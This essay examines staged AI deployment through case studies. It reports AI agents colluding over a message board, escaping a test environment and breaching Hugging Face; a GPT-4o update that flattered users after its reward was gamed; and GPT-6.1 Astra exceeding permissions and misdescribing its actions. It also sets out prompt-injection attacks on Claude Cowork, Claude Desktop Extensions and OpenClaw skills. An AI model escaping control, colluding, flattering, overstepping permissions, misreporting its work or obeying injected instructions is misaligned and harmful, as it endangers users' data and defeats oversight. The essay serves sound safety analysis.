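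Scale may also have created the danger. OpenAI intended to test agents working alone, but the configuration that ran had hundreds of agents sharing results and assigning each other work. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is an interaction effect, and the agents themselves supplied the missing means of communication. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. A trial of truly isolated agents would have missed this behaviour, however long it ran.

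Even so, the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, as CyberScoop reports from the company's technical report. OpenAI also told the investigators that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the shared software store where the agents later left their messages. The Next Web reported the company's own verdict under the headline *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The early stage did produce evidence of the danger, so the failure was in recognising it or acting on it.

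One reason may be that the test had weaker protection than OpenAI's products. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. For the hacking test, it had switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks because they would have prevented it from measuring what the models could do. That is a good reason, but it means the least restricted version of a model runs at the stage people tend to think of as safest.

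OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened.

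The two July disclosures both involve a notably persistent model, but that doesn't establish that the model that published the contest entry was also the main one in the attack. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the attacking agents to a "highly-persistent internal model" and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described the main model in the attack only as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

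### What outsiders could check

OpenAI is the only source for most of the July account. It chose the examples, rated the severity of the remaining failures and decided when the safeguards were good enough. It also had an interest in concluding that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment." The examples are embarrassing enough to make the account credible, but nobody outside the company has confirmed how many failures there were.

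The Hugging Face investigation was more independent. The three investigators were unpaid, though they used about $400,000 in free computing credits, and they read the agents' unredacted reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach were out of scope. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read much of them. They warned that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. The counts of 1,200 and 700 are approximate, but the records behind them cover most of the activity.

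The Next Web points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company has placed a model on the market. An internal research model can therefore fall outside this duty, even if the model harms another company.

In November 2026, OpenAI gave four organisations, including METR, continuing access to parts of its safety work. METR is to assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest training run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics thought the access fell well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't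 be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Slack messages could plausibly show whether staff noticed a warning sign in May and what they did about it.

### Three stages and a release that waited

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a restricted environment. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. During external deployment, it must also protect against misuse by large numbers of people.

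The step from research to internal deployment matters most for combinations. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, says OpenAI now keeps the environments where it trains its most advanced models off the live internet. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The model therefore gains several kinds of access at about the same time, and tests in the closed environment can reveal only some of the ways these might interact. Employees are the first to use the full combination, which is what an optimist about staged release would want, provided that monitoring is good and the model can't easily reach outsiders.

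OpenAI's containment has failed at least once since the summer. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been offline. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection was much faster than in July, but OpenAI was still slow to decide to stop the run. In August, the company had said that teams should pause a run if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a serious alert. After the incident, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and it has since built a control that can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds.

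OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a better recent example of review before external deployment. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, for complex tasks that need little human help, but shelved the release on 28 September. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking with the user, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and described its own actions inaccurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

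OpenAI did delay expansion in this case, although the product was weeks from launch. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and OpenAI acted without waiting for overwhelming evidence. This partly answers Brundage's worry that a company will keep shipping unless it has proof of imminent danger. But the decision came after two months of incidents and public criticism, and a company under less scrutiny might have decided differently.

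The shelved model also shows why a good record doesn't carry over from one version to the next. When OpenAI released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, it said that model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The shelved model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and the risk of unauthorised action. Providers that want agents to finish longer jobs will keep facing this trade-off.

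Jain added that OpenAI's bar is particularly high when it releases a model to users. That makes sense if users are the people most at risk. But the company that was broken into in July wasn't using the model, and a lower bar for internal work would have given it less protection than OpenAI's customers had.

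## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: combined changes that passed a small trial

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with a fault that its review of new models had failed to stop. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Sycophancy means flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of a sound answer. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement, then tried the combined version on a small number of users, who liked it.

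### How separate improvements may have added up

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small training adjustments independently, then combines them in a single model and evaluates that model before launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy once they were combined.

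In reinforcement learning, a late phase of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure correctness and another safety, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

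Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful when combined. In a hypothetical example, a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while newer signals based on what users like score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the newer signals have a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 against 0.66. If they have two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.68. Two changes that each shift a fifth of the weight to the newer signals would therefore pass when tested separately but fail when combined.

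OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights or report what happened when engineers left out one change at a time, which would show how much the combination mattered. A single change may also explain the flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to one cause, which was giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls the result reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing what the score was meant to encourage. If that was the whole cause, testing the feedback change alone might have revealed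 the problem, provided that someone had measured flattery.

### From rollout to rollback

After the small trial, OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* said the update improved problem-solving in science and mathematics, changed when the model saved memories and made it "more proactive". They did not mention the new reward signal.

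Complaints started right away. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Sam Altman had announced that the update improved the model's personality, but The Decoder (2025) reported on 26 April that he admitted it still "glazes too much", slang for flattering excessively.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI was sure that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes Altman's message of 29 April that the rollback was complete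 for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day.

### A trial that measured approval

OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before launch. It ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared material, and safety evaluations, which mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Staff experienced in designing the model's behaviour also talked to it. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of people using the old one.

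The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

The A/B test also looked good, but it could hardly serve as an independent check on the new training reward. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers users prefer, and by how they use the product, and the new reward was itself based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI gave users several candidate versions, and they preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. If flattery was part of HH's appeal, the trial helped to select the faulty version.

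More testers would not have helped. If users preferred the flattering version in 55 percent of comparisons, the margin of error would be about three percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and about a tenth of a point with a million. The larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the update, which was true. A trial with too few sessions can also miss a rare interaction, but this behaviour was common enough for the public to notice at once. OpenAI hasn't said how many people took part, though even 1 percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have been five million.

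A much smaller trial with a better measure could have caught the sycophancy. If one answer in ten was plainly sycophantic, a person reading 50 randomly chosen answers would have had a 99.5 percent chance of seeing at least one. That person would have needed to be looking for flattery and to have the authority to count it as a fault even when the user had given a thumbs-up.

A longer trial might also have helped. Fortune quoted a comment that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery once it is everywhere. OpenAI's first statement admitted that the company had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Participants in an A/B test also have few ways to explain what bothers them. After the general release, people could post screenshots, compare answers and describe the fault, and they identified it within days.

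Some of OpenAI's testers had come close to doing so before launch. The company says a few of them felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some were more worried about tone and style. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

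According to OpenAI, the testers sensed a problem but didn't identify it, while the employees say the testers identified it and the company launched anyway. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to its testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. Willison (2025) thought this was the biggest mistake. It also illustrates Brundage's point about the burden of proof, since a few people's unease could not outweigh a trial that users had enjoyed.

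### Found in days, but after everyone had it

On an optimistic but fair reading, OpenAI learned something from real use that its laboratory tests had missed, and it corrected the fault quickly, after a few days of bad answers. It identified the fault about two days after completing the rollout and had nearly finished removing it two days after that. Users did not have to install anything to get the old version back, because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. The mistake also led OpenAI to measure sycophancy before later launches.

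But the answers reached people on a service with about 500 million weekly users, and some of them were asking for personal advice. OpenAI wrote that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, so the possible harm went beyond irritating praise. The small trial had missed the problem and even produced evidence for expanding. The case therefore supports iterative deployment, even though staged deployment failed here.

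The rollback was also less complete than it appeared. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March that employees called GG. Altman had complained that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic, but the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, people had begun emailing Altman and other executives about conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as nobody else had. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

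Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't simply be blamed on the April update, which was available for only a few days, and outsiders can't easily establish ChatGPT's part in each. But they suggest that the update's flattery was discovered quickly only because it was so conspicuous. A milder form of the flattery stayed in the default model until OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August.

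### Memory was the only affordance

The case is limited as evidence about agents because the new reward signal and the fresher data were changes to training, and memory was the only affordance in the combination. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. Willison, who had long been suspicious of the feature, agreed that memory was not definitely a cause.

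Later experiments make it more plausible that memory contributed. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from those conversations, and used another model to judge whether the answers were too agreeable. Sycophancy increased by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini when the models had a memory profile, a summary of what a system has learned about its user. It did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

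Some of the increase may have little to do with knowing the user. Gemini became 9 percent more agreeable even when Jain and colleagues gave it synthetic conversations that came from none of the participants. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that, across three memory systems and five models, sycophancy was higher with the memory systems than when models received the earlier conversation in full. Much of that increase came from the step that extracts notes from a conversation, possibly because the notes keep a user's opinion and drop the discussion that cast doubt on it.

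Neither experiment tested the April version of GPT-4o, so they don't establish memory's contribution to its behaviour. They do show that the effect of memory depends on the model.

### The promised changes

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and explain each update's known limitations. It planned to add, "in some cases", an opt-in "alpha" stage in which users would try a model before launch and give OpenAI feedback.

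OpenAI has since begun measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. The offline improvement is less surprising because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers, which it had not done in the April trial, and found it 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. The system card doesn't report how common the behaviour was to begin with, so readers can't tell how much remained.

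OpenAI has since added other checks. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduces an evaluation for emotional reliance on the model, which the launch process in April did not cover. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer method, in which the company replays past conversations with a candidate model to see how it responds. This could reveal a change in tone without exposing any users to it, but someone still has to decide which kinds of behaviour to count.

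OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. The company also now announces even small changes to the model's tone, but it has been less consistent about disclosing limitations. Its release notes listed known problems with a voice update in June 2025, but the entries for GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 described only improvements.

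There is little public evidence of the opt-in alpha OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's model release notes up to May 2026 don't mention one. Its *ChatGPT release notes* for late September and October 2026 list betas for several features, including text messages from an agent, but no opt-in trial of a model update. In September 2025, TestingCatalog spotted a list of "Alpha models" in ChatGPT, apparently shown by accident. The list suggests some kind of alpha testing, though not necessarily the kind OpenAI had promised. The company may also have run such trials privately.

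OpenAI still releases some models in stages. On 7 October 2026 it began giving GPT-6 to paying ChatGPT subscribers, and free users were to follow from the next day. That gap was shorter than the time OpenAI took in April 2025 to recognise that its new model was flattering people.

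## Claude Cowork and Claude Desktop Extensions: a staged product and a user-made combination

OpenAI had nearly finished removing its flattering model two days after recognising the fault. Anthropic seems to have been slower in early 2026 to close a security gap in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, even though outside researchers had described the gap twice. In the same weeks, Anthropic declined to act on a report about two tools that users of its desktop app could combine themselves. Cowork was released in stages, but the combination of tools apparently had no staged release.

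### Two days into the preview

Anthropic opened Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for subscribers to its Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). Claude can read, edit and create files in a folder the user chooses. It can also use the user's existing connectors and work through Claude in Chrome. Anthropic said in its launch post, *Cowork* (2026), that it was releasing the agent early to learn what people would use it for, and encouraged users to try things they didn't expect to work.

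On 14 January the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes an attack on a Cowork user. The user connects a folder of confidential property documents, adds a file from the internet and asks Cowork to use that file to analyse the folder. The file contains hidden instructions. Cowork follows them and sends one of the documents to the attacker, without asking the user for approval at any point.

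As with the travel assistant, the attack required three affordances together: reading a stranger's text, access to private files and a way to send data out. Anthropic had tried to restrict the third. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one, and that code could contact only a short list of approved domains. The list included Anthropic's own service, because Cowork can't function without it. But that service also accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer, so an attacker with an account could receive stolen files there.

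Anthropic later described the incident in *How we contain Claude across products*. It had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent everything it can do at that address. Anthropic had therefore unintentionally allowed the agent to upload files to a stranger's account. This makes the counting problem worse than the calculation with ten switches suggests, because that calculation assumes somebody has a complete list of the switches.

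PromptArmor's main demonstration used Haiku, which was Anthropic's weakest model according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. In a separate test, Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate of successful attacks in Anthropic's November browser tests, leaked customer records by the same route. PromptArmor doesn't give a success rate for either model, so its demonstrations show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

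PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI products a company buys, and it advertises the service below the article. That is a reason to be wary of the article's tone, but Anthropic has confirmed the leak.

### The weakness was older than Cowork

On 25 October 2025, Johann Rehberger, who later found the attack on Claude Code's auto mode, reported the same weakness in the tool that runs code for Claude's chat service. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, his own account, describes how he combined two features Anthropic had recently added. One let Claude search the user's past conversations, which gave an attacker more to steal, and the other let Claude's code reach the network, which gave the attacker a way to send the data out. Instructions hidden in a document made Claude copy a past conversation and upload it to Rehberger's account.

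Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour because it considered the problem a matter of model safety, outside the scope of its programme for reporting security flaws. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic reversed this decision after he published his findings. On 30 October, Anthropic told him that such leaks were in scope and that there had been a "process hiccup". The weakness was still open 74 days later, when Cowork launched. PromptArmor described it as acknowledged but not fixed.

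Rehberger's report on the October flaw concerns the chat service, though some coverage, including the title of Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), places the flaw in Claude Code.

The dangerous interaction did come to light in those two days, while only Max subscribers had the product. But given this history, PromptArmor knew where to look, and Anthropic could have known too. Checking past security reports before 12 January might have revealed the problem without exposing any Cowork users. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had Claude Code write Cowork in about a week and a half, and the company said the new agent had the same foundations as Claude Code. Reusing parts in this way saves time but also carries their unfixed faults into the new product.

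The preview did show that the weakness now affected folders of files on the computers of people who weren't programmers, which is more serious than a leaked chat. The publicity may also have sped up the repair. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on 16 January that Anthropic had confirmed plans to change Cowork's virtual machine and how it interacts with the company's service. If the preview prompted that decision, it achieved something that a private report in October had not.

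### Wider access before the repair

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2025 | Rehberger reports the weakness, and Anthropic closes the report |
| 30 October 2025 | Anthropic accepts that such leaks are in scope |
| 12 January 2026 | Cowork opens to Max subscribers on Apple computers |
| 14 January 2026 | PromptArmor publishes its demonstration |
| 16 January 2026 | Cowork opens to Pro subscribers |
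| 23 January 2026 | Cowork opens to Team and Enterprise customers |
| 10 February 2026 | Cowork arrives on Windows |
| 9 April 2026 | General release on all paid plans |

Two days after the demonstration, Anthropic opened Cowork to subscribers on the much cheaper Pro plan, which cost $20 a month (Willison, 2026, *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*). On the same day, Apostol described the repair as planned. *Anthropic Opens Claude Cowork to All Paid Plans on macOS, Windows* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the date of general release.

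It's unclear exactly when Anthropic fixed the problem. Its May account of the incident, which Willison (2026) linked to the January finding, explains the fix but doesn't date it. *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* (Rentier Digital, 2026), a personal blog post, claims that Anthropic partially patched the problem in mid-February, but nobody else appears to have confirmed this. If that date is right, Anthropic expanded access three times before patching the problem, but patched it before general release.

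The optimistic argument for staged release requires expansion to pause once someone finds a dangerous interaction. Here, the finding was public and Anthropic had accepted it, but the number of people with the configuration still grew. Publication also raised the risk to each of them, because attackers could read the finding. PromptArmor said it published because Anthropic had left users to protect themselves, so they needed to know what an attack looked like.

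Anthropic may have had reasons to think the risk was tolerable. An attacker first had to get a malicious file in front of the agent, and neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic has reported a real victim. Anthropic had also warned that Cowork carried particular risks and advised people to keep sensitive files away from it and watch for suspicious actions. But its launch post suggested having Claude turn screenshots into a list of expenses, which involves files that people would rather keep private.

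Willison objected, as he had with the browser extension, that this asks too much of ordinary users. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace made a similar point to Apostol, arguing that people with technical knowledge can isolate an agent or avoid a risky connector, while others usually don't know how. Anthropic gives the same reason for running Cowork in a virtual machine, saying that an office worker shouldn't have to judge whether a line of code is dangerous. For several weeks, though, the defence against this attack depended partly on those workers noticing it.

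The fix was fairly simple. A program inside the virtual machine now inspects each request to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the token issued to that machine. Cowork can still connect to Anthropic's service, but it can't upload files to a stranger's account. Rehberger had proposed the same principle in October, that Claude's code should be able to communicate only with the logged-in user's account. So by January Anthropic knew about the problem and had an outline of the remedy, but it still had to prioritize the work and hold back expansion until the work was done.

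Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer. So this kind of theft would have been hard to spot in the server records, however many sessions the preview produced. PromptArmor found the problem by attacking the product on purpose.

The new check closes only one route out of the virtual machine. Rehberger had warned that other approved domains might allow similar leaks, and finding out would require a separate review of each.

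Anthropic's staff can also find dangerous combinations without a public preview. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful set of instructions, and Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs. When the team posted the instructions on Slack to discuss them, somebody thought of a second dangerous combination before anything went wrong. Some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack and might follow the instructions. The team added a marker to the text so that it would notice if an agent picked it up.

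### A calendar entry and a command

On 9 February, while Cowork was still in preview, the security firm LayerX published its report on Claude Desktop Extensions. These are connectors that people install in Claude's desktop app with one click, many of them from Anthropic's marketplace. Unlike Chrome extensions, which the browser restricts, desktop extensions can do whatever the user can do on the computer.

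LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack on a person who has connected Claude to a Google calendar and installed an extension that runs commands. The person asks Claude, in vague terms, to look at recent events and deal with them. One calendar entry contains instructions from an attacker, and Claude follows them by running the attacker's code on the computer. The calendar connector can't run code and the command extension doesn't read calendars, so the attack depends on Claude passing text from one to the other.

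Claude chooses which connectors to use for a task and in what order, so the user may never have thought about combining a calendar with a tool that runs commands. LayerX argues that no legitimate task requires calendar data to pass automatically to such a tool unless the user has knowingly agreed at least once. That is a little too strong if it means the user must agree to every transfer, since a programmer might well use calendar entries to start a weekly backup. But the programmer could approve that specific arrangement, and most other people would never need it.

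### Anthropic's reasons for declining a fix

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the company regards the connection between Claude Desktop and local MCP tools as a development tool for the user's own environment, where users choose what to install and permit. A spokesperson added that a victim must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts." Anthropic recommends the same caution with these tools as with any other third-party software.

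LayerX stresses that the attack needs no confirmation from the user, and it calls the flaw "zero-click". According to Anthropic, no confirmation appears because the user has already switched it off. Both can be true, but then the dangerous configuration requires not only a calendar and a command tool but also a permission setting that a cautious user might never choose.

A calendar program and a command window can sit on the same computer for years without one passing a stranger's text to the other as an instruction. Claude, which Anthropic makes, provides that link. This weakens Anthropic's comparison with ordinary software, though the comparison has some force, since nobody expects the maker of an operating system to prevent a person from installing a powerful program and then misusing it. The user agreed to each tool separately, perhaps months apart, so it is hard to say they gave informed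 consent to what the tools can do together.

Anthropic acknowledges part of this difficulty in its account of containment. It warns that checking a connector doesn't check the data that comes through it, as when a sound GitHub connector loads a poisoned document. Its directory of connectors is under continuing review, but a reviewer could approve both the calendar connector and the command extension because each works as described.

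This may be why systems for reporting security flaws handle interaction effects poorly. These systems work best when a researcher can identify a broken component, but in LayerX's case every component worked as intended. Anthropic wrote much the same about Cowork, where "the sandbox worked perfectly" but files were still exfiltrated. Anthropic initially ruled Rehberger's report out of scope and later reversed that decision, but it kept its decision on LayerX's report.

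Anthropic didn't dispute that the attack works under the conditions it described, but the severity is harder to judge. LayerX gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard severity scale, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, assigned the score himself. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* notes that LayerX shared no CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws. LayerX sells browser security and gains from alarm about agents, while Anthropic gains if responsibility rests with the user.

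### No stage for the pair

LayerX counted more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions affected by the flaw. It doesn't say how many of those users had both a calendar connector and a command tool, or how many had turned off the prompts.

Fifty extensions make 1,225 pairs. If 10,000 people each used exactly one pair and were spread evenly, each pair would have about eight users. Real users cluster around popular tools, so some pairs would have hundreds of users and many would have none. Even with a large user base, a particular combination can get very little use, and a user who runs into a problem may be one of only a handful with the same setup.

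Neither LayerX nor Anthropic describes a stage in which a small group tried the calendar and command tools together. Anthropic may have tested the pair internally, but its reply to LayerX left the choice of tools and permissions to the user. The first few people to install both tools were, in a sense, a test group, but they didn't know it, nobody was comparing their results, and no one could have held back the next installation if something had gone wrong.

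Anthropic controls the app that joins the tools, so it could have released the combination in stages. For example, it could have blocked commands that draw on outside content by default and allowed them at first only for a few hundred volunteers. It could also have required a fresh approval whenever such content led to a command, even from users who had turned off ordinary prompts. Any such rule would annoy some users and, like the remedy in *ChainCaps*, would depend on correct tool descriptions, but it would cover pairs of tools that nobody had tried yet.

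Anthropic recommends testing remote tools from outside its directory on fake data in a contained environment first. This is sensible advice for a company with a security team, but it probably would not have helped here, because a test calendar of invented meetings contains no attacker's instructions unless someone adds them.

Anthropic later removed the option to install extensions from local files in at least some versions of its desktop app, according to release notes from after 18 June (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic gives no reason in the entry, and the change alone would not stop someone from combining two extensions installed another way.

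### User-made pairs inside the staged product

The day after LayerX published its report, Anthropic brought Cowork to Windows with "all MCP connectors". People in the preview could now use their own combinations of tools in a product that Anthropic was releasing in stages. The list of expansions shows who could use Cowork and on which computers, but each person's configuration depended on what they had installed.

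Anthropic also changed Cowork's design. It had originally run the whole agent inside the virtual machine, but a failure there made Cowork unusable, so it moved the part that plans and responds outside and left code execution inside. Anthropic judged that this had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still restricted the code the agent ran. It also moved local MCP tools out to the user's computer, partly because some of them need to work with other programs there. Unlike the agent's code, these tools now ran outside the virtual machine, as they already did in Claude Desktop, and Anthropic left companies' administrators to decide which ones to allow.

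At general release in April, Anthropic gave those administrators finer controls. According to *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, they can disable particular actions within a connector, for example by letting it read but not write. An administrator who knows about the calendar problem could use this to disable commands altogether. The announcement doesn't mention a setting that allows commands except after Claude has read a calendar.

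SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that another security firm, Armadin, had found a way out of Cowork's isolation on Windows. Anthropic did not count this as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. Anthropic also continued to add affordances after general release. Its *Release notes* (2026) record that on 25 August it extended Claude's memory to Cowork sessions that run in the cloud and switched it on by default for individual subscribers. Three months earlier, Anthropic had named poisoned memory as a growing risk, because a malicious instruction saved in one session loads again in later ones. Nobody in the January preview could have encountered this problem through Cowork's memory, because Cowork didn't have one yet.

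## OpenClaw and public tool collections: combinations released without stages

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that anyone could download, change and run from its first day. It combined messaging, memory, file access and command execution in one package and let users add more. Anthropic could have staged the pairing of a calendar with a command tool, but nobody could have staged OpenClaw's combinations. This makes OpenClaw the hardest case for the view that combinations reach people gradually.

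### From one programmer's project to a crowd

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It was called Clawdbot by early January 2026, became Moltbot on 27 January after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and became OpenClaw three days later.

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram. The user chooses the model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) notes that on a personal machine OpenClaw can by default reach all the local files, passwords and services. Users extend it with skills, which are folders of written instructions.

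Interest in OpenClaw rose sharply in late January, around the launch of Moltbook, a forum meant for AI agents. By 2 March, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks, or copies, on GitHub. Moltbook gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. The number of OpenClaw users is unknown, because stars are only bookmarks and Moltbook couldn't at first check whether a poster was an agent. Even so, 1 percent of Moltbook's figure would be 26 times the size of Anthropic's first browser pilot.

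### Malicious skills arrived with the users

OpenClaw's users share skills on a public site called ClawHub. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports that attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January, disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* reports that the security firm Koi discovered a much larger campaign on 1 February. According to Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 apparently from that campaign.

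Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a common attack in which a skill begins with a fake setup step containing an encoded command. An agent that follows the step decodes the command, then downloads and runs a program that steals data from the user's Mac. The theft depends on a combination of affordances, because an agent that can read the skill but can't run commands can't start the program.

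The first of these uploads came in the same week that OpenClaw became popular. Even a well-monitored trial with a thousand users in December would probably have missed the danger. As with hidden text on hotel pages, attackers had little reason yet to target so few users.

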